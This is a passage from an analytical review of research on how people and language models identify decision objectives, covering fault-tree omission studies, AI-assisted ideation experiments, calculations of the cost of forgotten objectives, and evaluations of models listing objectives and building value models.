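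The bottom row adds the first group's shares for the missing branches to the 7.8 percent it gave to "all other". People who saw the first pruned tree should have moved 39 percentage points into "all other", but they moved about 6. They gave the rest to the battery, fuel system and engine branches, which they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

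The researchers repeated the study with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6 percent to "all other". Those who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5 percent, when they should have given it 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the lay people, which is a little harsh, because the mechanics made about two fifths of the adjustment they should have made and the students about a sixth. The comparison is rough, since there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. Still, mechanics know that cars have ignition systems, and they failed to add more than half of the missing share to "all other".

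Something similar could happen when people weight objectives. Suppose the person with two job offers has to divide 100 points among pay, prestige and "anything else". Family time may get far fewer points than if it had its own line. The difference would go to pay and prestige, and nothing would look wrong because the points would still add up to 100.

Giving little probability to "all other" may be a sensible inference. Readers could reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree was an expert and included the important causes, just as a student might take a master list as a hint about what matters when choosing a school. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One was availability, the tendency to judge a cause to be common if examples come easily to mind, which would lead people to underestimate causes missing from the tree.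 The other was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable, for instance, could count it under the battery when the starting system is missing.

The study varied how credible the fault tree's cover story was, and separately recorded which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity that the tree's designer could not remove made the problem worse. Credibility explained none of the error, although people had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

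This weakens the charitable reading for diagrams of car trouble. The same may not be true for objectives, because someone who is unsure what to care about has fewer other clues than a driver has about batteries.

### When the examples come from an AI

An AI system can offer ready-made objectives, like the sample list, or ask questions, which is closer to supplying category names. The experiments comparing these uses are mostly about creative ideas, so they are only indirect evidence about objectives.

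*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of order. Sixty people recruited online wrote ideas to support a health claim, such as that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas of their own before they could use it.

People who thought first had ideas that overlapped less with the AI's. They also felt more autonomy and ownership, gave themselves more credit and had more confidence in their creativity. They produced more ideas, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), and the variety within each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.189). With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

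The reduced overlap is partly built into the design, because people can't copy ideas they haven't seen yet. The researchers also measured overlap by shared words, so someone who paraphrased the AI thoroughly would look original. The people who thought first spent longer on the task, about 12 minutes against under 10, and the extra effort might explain some of their extra ideas. The experiment therefore reproduces the tendency to stick to the examples provided, which Bond and colleagues suspected in their students. It doesn't establish that seeing an AI's ideas first makes a person think of fewer things, which is what part-list cueing would predict. A group working without any AI would have helped settle that.

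Earlier research on examples is also mixed. Qin and colleagues cite work in which seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming reduced the variety of ideas, and work in which early or repeated exposure to examples improved creativity. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which people read lists of ideas that a language model had produced beforehand, is a closer parallel to part-list cueing. According to *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025), the lists could improve people's performance while they had them but hinder it when they later worked alone.

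The evidence against AI suggestions is stronger when range means how much people differ from one another. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reviews a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who used AI wrote more creative stories individually, but their stories became more alike. It also describes an experiment in which designers who used an AI image generator produced less varied and less original work than those who used an image search or no aid, and often imitated the AI's pictures.

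Part of the reason may be that the AI's ideas are alike to begin with. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares product ideas from people and from language models. The AI's ideas were better on average. Better writing does not seem to explain this, since having an AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style made no meaningful difference to how willing people were to buy the products. But the AI's ideas were also more similar to one another, by a margin that ranged from small to very large depending on the measure. If a model's objectives are similar in the same way, its list could resemble the four sample objectives about MBA programmes, which were all reasonable but mostly about the same thing.

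This matters more for groups than for individuals. If all twelve Seagate executives had started from the same model's suggestions, each might have brought a longer list to the meeting, but the combined list might have been shorter. Bond and colleagues advise group members to list their objectives separately before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas draws them away from their own.

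Coming up with ideas before using AI may not protect people's thinking if the AI then takes over. Maier and colleagues had 486 people propose new uses for car sensors and then refine their ideas, either alone or with a language model. In one version the model rewrote the idea by itself. In others it offered suggestions or asked questions while the person did the writing. Car industry experts rated quality, and the researchers measured diversity by how similar the texts were in meaning.

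Rewriting improved quality a great deal, but it made people's ideas more alike and left people feeling less ownership of them. Suggestions and questions also improved quality, without either drawback, and questions even increased diversity. The researchers found the same pattern with 640 people working on product ideas. Unlike the sample objectives in the MBA experiment, the suggestions did no visible harm, perhaps because they came after people had an idea of their own. The success of the questions roughly fits the work on category names and warnings, since a question can prompt people to return to their own ideas without giving them the answer.

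None of these experiments repeats the fault-tree test with an AI. To do that, researchers would give people an AI's list of objectives with some important ones removed, then ask how much of what they care about is missing. Judging by the mechanics' results, even people who know the subject well would underestimate how much is missing.

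## Whether a better formulation leads to a better choice

Helping people identify more of their objectives is worthwhile only if it leads them to better decisions. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that their studies offer no direct evidence that it does. They think missing objectives obviously leads to worse decisions, since so many people believe that thinking about objectives helps, but that belief is what needs testing. They suggested giving people a hypothetical decision and checking whether help with their objectives led them to break fewer rules of rational choice. That test would not quite settle the question, because someone can choose consistently while pursuing only some of their objectives.

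A person who forgets a fundamental objective may compare the options badly, as with the two job offers, and a person who forgets a means objective may never think of a good option. Researchers have studied the search for options mostly by experiment and the comparison of options mostly by calculation. Studies of organisations cover the whole decision, but it is hard to separate the effect of formulation from other influences.

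### Decisions in organisations

The management researcher Paul Nutt spent about twenty years collecting cases of organisational decisions. In *The Formulation Processes and Tactics Used in Organizational Decision Making* (1993), he used 163 of them to study how managers formulate problems, and he identified four processes. Roughly, managers can start from a solution somebody already favours (idea), from a complaint (issue) or from a result they want (objective-directed), or they can change how people see the situation (reframing). He judged the success of each process by whether the organisation adopted the decision, by its merit and by how long it took.

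The decisions in this design were real, but the managers were not assigned to a process at random. Those who began with an objective may have had more time, a simpler problem or a calmer organisation, any of which could produce a good result by itself. The ranking of the four processes therefore cannot show how much of the difference in results came from formulation. Two of the three measures are also only loosely related to the quality of the choice, since an organisation can adopt a bad plan quickly.

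Nutt's *Evaluating Complex Strategic Choices* (1998) is closer to the question of omissions. Bond and colleagues cite it as demonstrating that a wider set of criteria leads to better decisions, and that firms often use too few criteria when they evaluate strategic options. "Demonstrates" seems too strong to me for case studies. A firm that takes a decision seriously will probably consult more people and gather more data as well as list more criteria, so the better decisions may result from that general care rather than from the criteria.

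Other things besides formulation also go wrong in these cases. Nutt (1999) traces failure to managers' poor tactics in general. Nearly everyone he surveyed knew that letting people take part in a decision helps to win their acceptance, but managers let them take part in only one decision in five. Under time pressure, managers copied what a respected organisation had done, which often led to unexpected difficulties and delays. Copying is a failure of formulation, because the manager adopts a solution without checking that the other organisation had the same problem. Leaving people out is partly a failure of formulation too, because they might have raised objectives that nobody else did. But it also loses their support, and a well-formulated plan can fail without it.

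According to Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, Lyles analysed 33 case histories from large American companies in 1981 and found that 75 percent of the problems that went through problem solving had to go back to formulation. They take this as a sign that many managers had defined the problem badly or skipped formulation. That is a fair reading, but the figure also suggests that companies can recover from a bad formulation, since in these cases they noticed and tried again. They lost time and money, and perhaps opportunities, in doing so. Companies that never noticed are harder to count, a difficulty Kimball also faced.

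### Whether objectives lead to better options

Experiments solve the main problem with case histories because they can assign people to a way of thinking. León's *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (1999) compared starting from values with starting from options. Two groups each built a structure of objectives for the same decision, with fourteen independent assessments per group. According to Selart and Johansen's *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, one group was told to define every kind of objective a solution should meet and then list solutions, while the other listed solutions first and objectives afterwards. The group that started from values produced more options and more varied ones.

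Bond and colleagues add that starting from values gave a more inclusive picture of the decision. Some of that probably came from the instructions, because León asked only one group for every possible kind of objective. The gain in options is more interesting, since the instructions did not ask that group for more options.

In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) turned to decisions that mattered to the participants personally. Across five studies, they found that prompting people with objectives helped them think of more and better options. In a later paper, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, Siebert found that such prompts could substitute for experience, which takes much longer to acquire, in some kinds of decision. Part of the improvement seems to have come from the number of objectives people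 considered while thinking of options. This is the best evidence for the mechanism Keeney proposed, but the experimenters could assign only the prompt. The number of objectives considered was partly up to each person, and a more diligent person might both consider more objectives and think of better options.

*Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* used a decision tool built on Keeney's method to study German students. It goes much further, calling the method's success "proven in many studies" and citing Siebert and Keeney as its example. But the studies don't all agree.

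Selart and Johansen recruited 70 human resources employees at a large Swedish organisation, and 65 finished. In a 40-minute session, the employees suggested ways for the organisation to save 20,000 Swedish crowns in the coming budget year. About half, assigned at random, also received a set of objectives and benefits that a good solution would achieve. This group produced fewer ideas, about 12 per person against 17, although the researchers had expected it to produce more. The researchers then rated every idea for innovativeness from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from. Ideas from the group with objectives averaged 4.38, and those from the other group averaged 3.42. An independent rater agreed with these ratings reasonably well.

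The researchers conclude that objectives improve the quality of ideas, but that depends on what counts as quality. People without the objectives suggested cutting unnecessary staff costs and introducing fees. People with the objectives suggested better leadership, more planning and larger health programmes for staff. Those ideas are more visionary, as the researchers say, but the task was to save a modest sum within a year, and a larger health programme might well cost more than that sum. Nobody rated whether the ideas would save the money.

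The numbers in the Swedish study and León's may have gone in opposite directions because León's participants wrote their own objectives, while the Swedish employees were given theirs for practical reasons. An objective can remind people of options they would otherwise miss, but it can also help them decide which ideas to discard. Perhaps objectives act more as a filter when somebody else has written them, which would fit with the four sample objectives giving the MBA students no measurable help. Selart and Johansen offer another explanation: people are more effective with techniques they are used to, and most people are used to starting from solutions.

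It is also unclear whether having fewer but better-rated ideas is an advantage. Selart and Johansen cite research by Girotra and colleagues, who found that the quality of a group's best ideas depends on the average quality, the number of ideas, how much they vary and how well the group can tell which are good. The objectives raised the average quality but reduced the number of ideas. A decision needs only one option, and the best of 17 mixed ideas may be better than the best of 12 good ones. The ability to tell which ideas are good matters when people choose, and none of these experiments followed people through to a choice. They show that objectives can improve the options, but not whether people then pick a good one.

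The contrast between "values first" and "options first" may also be too sharp. Corner, Buchanan and Henig argue in *A Dynamic Model For Structuring Decision Problems* that criteria and options shape each other while the decision maker learns what they prefer. If so, someone who starts with options and revisits their objectives twice could do as well as someone who starts with objectives and never revisits them.

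### When a forgotten objective changes the choice

Once the options are fixed, the effect of forgetting an objective can be calculated. F. Hutton Barron published an article in 1987 on how missing attributes affect the selection of the best option, and returned to simplified value models in 1988 in *Limits and extensions of equal weights in additive multiattribute models*. Researchers studying this effect usually generate many imaginary decisions, choose once with the full model and once with a reduced one, and count how often the two choices agree. In simple cases, they can calculate the rate of agreement exactly.

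Suppose someone has fourteen objectives of equal weight, about as many as the business students ticked, and remembers seven. Suppose also that the options' scores on each objective follow a bell curve, and that a good score on one objective tells you nothing about the others. The total on the seven remembered objectives then has a correlation of ρ = √(7/14), or 0.71, with the total on all fourteen. With two options, the chance that both totals favour the same one is

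1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which comes to exactly 75 percent, where tossing a coin would give 50. The correlation has a useful meaning of its own. Someone who picks at random gets an average option, and someone who uses all fourteen objectives gets a better one. Choosing by the seven remembered objectives captures 71 percent of that improvement on average, however many options there are.

If the objectives are related, so that any two have a correlation of r, then with n objectives and k of them remembered the formula becomes

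ρ = √[ k(1 + (n − 1)r) / n(1 + (k − 1)r) ]

The table uses these formulas, and similar ones for mistakes people make after listing their objectives. In the rows with unequal weights, the heaviest objective counts 14 times as much as the lightest, and the other weights are evenly spaced between them.

| Mistake, with fourteen objectives | Share of the possible improvement captured | Chance of picking the better of two options |
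|---|---|---|
| Forgets seven, equal weights, objectives unrelated | 71% | 75% |
| Forgets seven, equal weights, correlation of 0.3 | 94% | 88% |
| Forgets seven, equal weights, correlation of −0.05 | 50% | 67% |
| Forgets the seven lightest, unequal weights | 93% | 88% |
| Forgets the seven heaviest, unequal weights | 37% | 62% |
| Forgets none, treats unequal weights as equal | 88% | 84% |
| Forgets none, but half the variation in scores is error | 71% | 75% |

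Leaving out an objective is nearly harmless when it is correlated with the objectives that remain. If firms that pay well also tend to train people well, a job-seeker who forgets about training will usually end up with good training anyway, as long as that pattern holds. Bond and colleagues point out that models of choice built on the objectives people report will often suffer from omitted variable bias, in which the model attributes the effect of an unlisted factor to a listed one. A model that leaves out training would overstate how much people care about pay, and would mispredict their choices when a firm offered high pay but no training.

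The correlation of −0.05 is stronger than it looks, because with fourteen objectives the average correlation cannot fall below about −0.08. Negative correlations are also more likely in practice than they may seem, because people drop an option early if it is worse on everything, and the options that reach a shortlist tend to be good at different things. Someone comparing shortlisted options therefore has less protection than someone looking at the whole market.

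Which objectives a person forgets matters a great deal. The full-time MBA students tended to remember their most important objectives, so the ones they forgot were generally less important. Omissions may also be smaller when researchers count only ends, not means. In a Swiss study of maternity care, *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, 21 people listed 82 percent of their own fundamental goals before they saw a master list, then recognized about one more each. That list had only eight goals, which left less to recognize. Someone who forgets one of five equal and unrelated objectives picks the better of two options 85 percent of the time, which is much less alarming than 75 percent.

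The last row of the table bears most on whether formulation is the decisive step. In this calculation, forgetting half of your objectives does exactly as much harm as remembering all of them but judging the options so roughly that half of the variation in your scores is error. Bad information can therefore do as much damage as a bad formulation. People who call formulation decisive usually compare a bad formulation with good later work, which makes formulation look far more important than anything else.

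There is also a formal test for whether leaving out a criterion is harmless for a particular set of options. Some methods work backwards from a person's stated preferences to a value model that would produce them. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) defines a "supporting criteria set" as any subset of the criteria from which such a model can still reproduce the stated preferences. There may be several. If someone's ranking of three flats fits a model that uses only rent and commuting time, those two criteria are enough for ranking these flats. A fourth flat that is cheap and central but damp might require another criterion. The test also takes the person's ranking as given, so if they forgot about noise when they ranked the flats, the smaller model will reproduce that mistake.

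These calculations assume that a person has a complete list of objectives with fixed weights, which the research on constructed preferences disputes. They also assume that scores follow a neat bell curve, but real scores don't. The calculations understate the harm of forgetting an objective because they hold the options fixed, which leaves out any option that objective would have suggested. Because they only add up scores, they also understate the harm when the person would have set a minimum on the forgotten objective.

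### Comparing people's choices with their values

*Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) measured how far people's decisions about sharing patient data departed from their own values, which ratings of options and simulated choices do not show. Reflecting on their values brought people's decisions closer to those values if they cared a lot about privacy. The study found no such improvement among people with below-average privacy concerns.

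This is roughly what the value model would predict, since bringing an objective to mind can change a choice only if the person gives that objective some weight. It is also a reason not to recommend the same exercise to everyone. The study found no significant benefit from simply slowing people down when they already had to make an active decision. An exploratory analysis found that people who knew more about the decision chose more in line with their values. Knowing the facts may therefore have mattered as well as knowing what they wanted, although people who care about privacy may have made more effort to learn the facts.

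The evidence is still narrow. Data sharing is a decision with few options and one prominent concern, and the screen, like a master list, may have strengthened the concern people were asked about. If so, a decision that fits that concern better isn't clearly better for the person. Asking people some months later whether they still agreed with their choice would help show whether the decision was better for them or only fit the strengthened concern better.

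### How strong a claim the evidence supports

The evidence supports calling problem formulation important for decisions in general, but not decisive. None of these studies gave only some people help with their objectives before a choice with serious consequences and then tracked how the choices turned out. The Decision Education Foundation warns that the later steps may be useless after a wrong frame, but that is the worst case. In most of Lyles's company cases, somebody could go back and reformulate the problem.

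Formulation matters most when a person chooses once, from a shortlist of options with different strengths, and cannot easily reverse the choice. Choosing a job, school or medical treatment is often like this, and forgetting an important consideration can then determine the outcome. A bad formulation mostly wastes time if the decision is a business problem that the company will revisit next quarter, and it has almost no effect if the options hardly differ on whatever is missing.

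The stronger word may also suit decisions that an organisation formulates once and then applies to thousands of people. For example, an American algorithm predicted patients' health costs although its users wanted to know who was sickest. The patients had no chance to add an objective, and a cost prediction can be accurate without prompting anyone to reconsider the question.

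## Language models asked to list objectives for published decisions

People who worry about forgetting an important objective can now get a list from a language model in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2025) tested how good such lists are by comparing them with objectives that decision analysts had already published.

### Six decisions and two prompts

Simon and Siebert chose six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis*, each of which explains how its authors arrived at their objectives. The papers cover evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, energy use in the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity, automated driving and choosing which new drugs to develop. All six are decisions made by organisations or policymakers. Personal decisions would have been harder to score, because two people choosing between the same jobs can reasonably have different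 objectives.

For each decision, the researchers gave two prompts to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The first imitated a layperson, with one sentence asking for objectives for, say, measures to evacuate large buildings. The researchers described each decision in their own words so that the model would be less likely to simply draw on the published paper. A second sentence in the same prompt told the model to begin each objective with "maximize" or "minimize", because in early trials the models had tended to give general headings followed by single words or phrases.

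The detailed prompt also explained the difference between fundamental and means objectives, asked for fundamental ones only, and listed nine properties that Keeney says a good set of objectives should have. Simon and Siebert then scored all twelve lists on these nine properties, from 1 (the list clearly lacks the property) to 7 (it clearly has it).

| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
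| Essential | Every objective matters for finding the best option | 3 |
| Controllable | The choice of option affects how well one does on the objective | 5 |
| Complete | The set covers everything that might reasonably change the choice | 2.75 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | Someone can get the information needed to score the options | 5 |
| Decomposable | People can judge the options on one objective at a time and then add up the results | 2.75 |
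| Nonredundant | No concern counts twice | 3 |
| Concise | Very similar objectives form one group | 2 |
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow the wording | 6.25 |

Some criteria for good objectives are easy to confuse. For a person choosing between two job offers, "minimize weekly hours" is measurable, but it is operational only if someone at each firm will disclose the actual hours. "Minimize income tax rates" is not controllable, since neither job changes the rates. "Maximize the quality of the canteen" is controllable but probably isn't essential. Decomposability is close to the preferential independence that the value model needs.

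The two authors each scored every list alone, then discussed the decisions and the properties and made a few small changes. Their final scores had a rank correlation of 0.927. Where they differed by one point, they took the midpoint, and they discussed the four larger differences. At least one author from each original paper then reviewed the scores. These reviewers found the scores generally reasonable but suggested some adjustments, such as a higher completeness score for one decision because the missing objectives were relatively unimportant.

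### Sound objectives in poor lists

The model did well on the properties of individual objectives, except that many objectives weren't essential. It did badly on all four properties of the set as a whole. Most of its lists had 20 objectives, with no grouping.

The model's two lists for evacuating tall buildings contained many means objectives and left out the running of the property, the risks to responders and the effects on friends and relatives. Both scored 1.5 for completeness. Their length alone was not the problem, because Keeney's workshop on the same decision, which supplied the objectives for the first comparison, also ended with nineteen objectives.

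These omissions could change a decision. Suppose a building's owner is choosing between having firefighters climb the stairs to carry people down and installing protected lifts. If the two plans save about the same number of occupants and the first is cheaper, the owner will choose the first, because the list of objectives omits the danger to the firefighters.

| Decision | Completeness, simple prompt | Completeness, detailed prompt | Examples of what was missing |
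|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating large buildings | 1.5 | 1.5 | Running of the property, risks to responders, effects on relatives |
| Appraising junior soldiers | 2.5 | 3.5 | Motivation, resilience and work ethic, with the simple prompt |
| Defence energy | 6 | 5.5 | Very little |
| Cybersecurity | 1.5 | 3 | Most of the harm an attack does, with the simple prompt |
| Automated driving | 2 | 2 | Speed and comfort |
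| Developing new drugs | 5 | 5 | Reducing the economic cost to society |

The median was 2.75, but the lists were nearly complete for two decisions and clearly incomplete for four. Simon and Siebert suggest that the model did well on defence energy because the original objectives came from public documents that were probably in its training data. If so, the model was better at recalling objectives already written down than at working out new ones.

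The scorers may also have influenced the split. The two decisions with high completeness scores come from the defence paper, which Simon co-wrote, and the drug paper, which Siebert co-wrote. They may have been readier to recognise their own objectives when the model worded them differently. Their co-authors on those papers reviewed the scores, which is some protection, but scorers with no connection to any of the papers would have been better.

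Simon and Siebert also have no human scores to compare with the models' scores, because they used the published lists as a benchmark without rating them on the nine properties and didn't ask ordinary people to write lists. The nearest thing to a human comparison is a comment from Keeney, who called the two evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create" but added that neither should be used for a serious analysis, because they were not limited to fundamental objectives. His first remark is plausible, given how much the Seagate executives left out, but it is one expert's impression. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for judging what models and people each contribute to a decision, which is the kind of comparison this study needs.

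### Why the means objectives stayed in

The detailed prompt included an instruction to leave out means objectives, which the model largely failed to follow. Scores were higher with the detailed prompt in 15 of the 54 pairs, ten of them by only half a point, and lower in six. Several of the original papers' authors remarked on how similar the two sets of lists were.

The means objectives account for much of the low scoring on several properties. For automated driving, the model listed "Minimize Response Time" and "Minimize False Positives and Negatives." Both mostly serve safety, since a slow response, for example, can cause a crash. That makes the list redundant as well as hard to decompose. The list also omitted speed and comfort, so a car that drove very slowly everywhere would do well on it.

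Simon and Siebert offer several explanations for the means objectives. The six decisions are complicated and unusual, so the model's training text may contain little about them. Models also learn from text by people outside decision analysis, who are much less familiar with the distinction between means and ends. People make the same mistake, and Simon and Siebert cite Runge and Walshe, who found that organisations with a scientific culture are often distracted by how a system works when they should be asking what they want from it.

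Another reason may be that an objective's wording does not show whether it is a means to another objective. "Minimize response time" and "minimize deaths" have the same form. To tell them apart, analysts take a separate step after they have a list and ask why each objective matters. The detailed prompt gave the model a definition and asked for a finished list, but the definition did not make the model take that step. Simon and Siebert did not try a prompt that made the model compare its objectives two at a time, so this explanation is untested.

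### What better prompting and expert criticism repaired

The researchers tried two other remedies on the cybersecurity and drug decisions. The first was chain-of-thought prompting, which guides a model through intermediate steps. They added a text by Keeney describing nine ways to find objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option. The second was to criticise the first list and ask for a revision. The critic could point out, for example, that two objectives were not decomposable, but could not tell the model how to restate them because that would give away the answer.

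| | Cybersecurity, detailed prompt | Cybersecurity, both remedies | Drugs, detailed prompt | Drugs, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Decomposable | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Concise | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |

Simon and Siebert measure the overall gain with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the lists made with a remedy is higher than one from the lists made without it, minus the chance that it is lower. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the score with the remedy is always higher. They report 0.167 for chain-of-thought prompting, 0.231 for criticism and 0.386 for the two together. Recalculating from their published scores gives the same first two figures but about 0.52 for the third, so the paper may understate the combined gain.

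Neither remedy alone did much to reduce redundancy. Together, they cut each list to six objectives and removed several means objectives, but they did little to make the lists more complete. Completeness rose by only one point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drugs.

A missing objective is harder for a reader to fix than a means objective that should not be on the list. Someone who knows the "why does it matter?" test can remove the means objectives from a list of 20 in an hour, but tidying the list won't reveal what is missing. A short, well-organised list might even make the gap harder to notice because it looks complete, as the pruned fault trees did.

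The results for the remedies come from two decisions, with one scored list for each combination. Simon and Siebert also wrote the criticisms themselves and knew which lists had received them. As they point out, the method needs an expert critic, so a layperson couldn't easily copy it.

### A procedure in four steps

Simon and Siebert propose a procedure that divides the work between people and a model.

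1. People write their own objectives first, and then a model produces a separate list from a detailed prompt.
2. People merge the two lists, keeping an objective that appears on only one of them if it is essential and not redundant.
3. The model improves the wording of individual objectives, and people then group similar ones, remove overlaps and make the set decomposable.
4. People check whether the whole set reflects the decision, and go back to an earlier step if it doesn't.

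People list their objectives first so that the model's list doesn't anchor them. Simon and Siebert also worry that decision makers will simply accept whatever a model offers, and there is some reason for concern. In *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025), a model inferred what its users were trying to achieve. The users rated most of its suggestions useful, and almost none chose to write their own objective. The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions were relevant, but users may also have found it easier to accept a reasonable suggestion than to think of an alternative.

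Simon and Siebert return to defence energy to demonstrate the procedure. They start with a human list of nine objectives, including energy cost, environmental impact, dependence on foreign sources, domestic jobs and political friction. The model's list has twelve. They keep the six objectives that appear on both lists in some form and add three others: energy consumption from the human list, and security against hostile interference and the logistical burden of supply from the model's. They drop domestic jobs and political friction.

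The model then rewrites the nine objectives. "Minimize energy consumption" becomes a goal of reducing energy use "without reducing mission capability", and the logistical burden becomes the weight, volume and complexity of energy systems. In the human part of the third step, Simon and Siebert combine continuity of supply with protection from attack. They remove operational readiness because it is a means to mission capability, and they remove the objective about weight and complexity because other objectives cover its effects. They shorten the energy-use objective to "Maximize mission capability."

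The final list has six objectives:

- Minimize vulnerability of supply and logistics
- Maximize protection of air, water and land from energy-related harm
- Minimize reliance on energy sources that adversaries control or that are prone to disruption
- Maximize safety of personnel who produce, transport and use energy
- Maximize net economic impact
- Maximize mission capability

Even this list has some overlap. Simon and Siebert acknowledge that, for the organisation as a whole, less vulnerable supply is a means to mission capability and personnel safety. Relying less on adversaries seems to be a means to the same ends, so the same concern could still count three times.

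The example also makes it hard to tell what the model added. All six final objectives have a counterpart on the human list that began the exercise. The model's only distinct contribution to the final set was the threat of hostile interference, which became part of the first objective. But Simon and Siebert made up the human list for the demonstration, and Simon already knew what the finished set looked like. The example explains how to follow the procedure, but testing it would require giving the procedure to some groups and ordinary brainstorming to others, then comparing their lists.

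### Other models and newer ones

GPT-4o mini produced every list scored in the main results. INFORMS, which publishes the journal, names the larger GPT-4o in its press release, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), so readers who see only the release may think a stronger model produced the scores. Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly the same pattern. They also found it for three decisions from papers in other journals.

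Gemini gave shorter lists than the other models. Its list for defence energy had six objectives, including using more renewable energy, relying less on fossil fuels and wasting less energy in logistics. Most of the six are means rather than ends, several overlap, and none covers cost, the safety of personnel or whether the armed forces can do their job.

All of these models are now old, and there seems to be no published retest on the nine properties with the models of 2026, which are far more capable and may well follow an instruction to leave out means objectives. But greater capability doesn't guarantee a better formulation. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested eleven models available in August and September 2026 on a related task, and found that they often missed a crucial feature of the problem unless the prompt raised it. The scores from *ChatGPT vs. Experts* are probably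 out of date, but its distinction between good objectives and a good set of objectives is still useful for testing newer models.

### Which values models favour in personal dilemmas

The study leaves out personal decisions, though people often ask chatbots about them. No reference list can establish what a particular person should want, but researchers can still check whether models favor some values when they have to choose.

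In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, one each for careers, friendship, questions for men, and questions for women. Each dilemma had two options with their costs and benefits. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment and stability in a choice between moving to a city and staying in a small town. The researchers then grouped 2,288 different values into four broad ones: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

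GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one option for every dilemma, without explaining the choice. The researchers calculated how often each value won against each of the other three and averaged the three rates. If growth won 60 percent of its contests with connection, 55 percent with security and 50 percent with achievement, its overall rate would be 55 percent.

Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models. Growth did better than connection and security, but not reliably better than achievement. Chen and colleagues say the preference for growth over connection held in every forum, although for DeepSeek the difference was not statistically significant in the men's forum (p = 0.10), which supplied only 389 of the posts. The models adapted somewhat to the topic, giving more weight to security in the women's forum than in the careers forum. Reversing the order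 of the options left about 92.5 percent of choices unchanged, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a tendency to pick the first option.

It is harder to say whether the pattern is a bias, because the study does not compare the models' choices with people's. In the friendship forum, many dilemmas set security against connection or commitment. If a post describes a friend who treats the writer badly, advice to end the friendship counts against connection, though most sensible people would give the same advice. The study also reduces each option to one value, and GPT-4o, one of the three models tested, chose that value. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 800 of these labels and accepted 92 percent.

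A lean towards growth would matter more if people picked it up from the models, and early evidence suggests that something similar can happen. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 Americans, in which interacting with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns and away from social ones. The control group read considerations written by models but could not reply, which suggests that the conversation had an effect beyond that of reading a list. Although the shift was temporary, a decision made during it, such as accepting a job offer, may affect a person for years.

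People may also be less committed to goals a model writes than to their own. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), model-written goals scored higher on quality than goals people wrote for themselves (4.69 against 3.70), but people felt less commitment to them (4.53 against 6.05 out of 7) and less ownership of them (4.19 against 6.22). Both gaps persisted at a follow-up. The study covered goals to pursue rather than objectives for comparing options, and people can recognise a suggested objective as their own. Still, the result suggests a reason for caution about a model's list of objectives, even a well-written one.

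### Models that build the whole decision

Researchers have also asked language models to do the parts of building a value model that come after listing objectives. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) tested ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, and DeepSeek-V3 on every stage of a method called DEX. DEX scores options in words such as "poor" and "good" and uses written rules to combine the scores. For instance, a rule might rate a car's purchase cost as "medium" if its price is low and its registration fee is high.

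The decision was which electric car to buy in Slovenia for up to 35,000 euros. Both chatbots gave long, organised lists of criteria within about a minute. Bohanec and colleagues, who have decades of experience with the method, call this the most important contribution of language models to such decisions and think it can save days or weeks of work. They compare ChatGPT's tree of criteria, which had 29 items at the ends of its branches, to the work of the best university students.

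They were rating the lists by eye, and their praise doesn't conflict with Simon and Siebert's low scores. The car lists have the same fault. DeepSeek listed battery size next to driving range, although it noted that a larger battery matters for range. ChatGPT's tree includes both peak charging power and charging time, but a driver waiting at a charging station cares only about the time.

The chatbots did worse at the later stages. They could write sensible rules, but the rules reflected preferences generalised from the chatbots' training text instead of the buyer's own. A buyer who tows a caravan would have to notice that the rules undervalue towing and ask for a change. The ChatGPT model has 20 separate rule tables, so noticing this would take a lot of checking.

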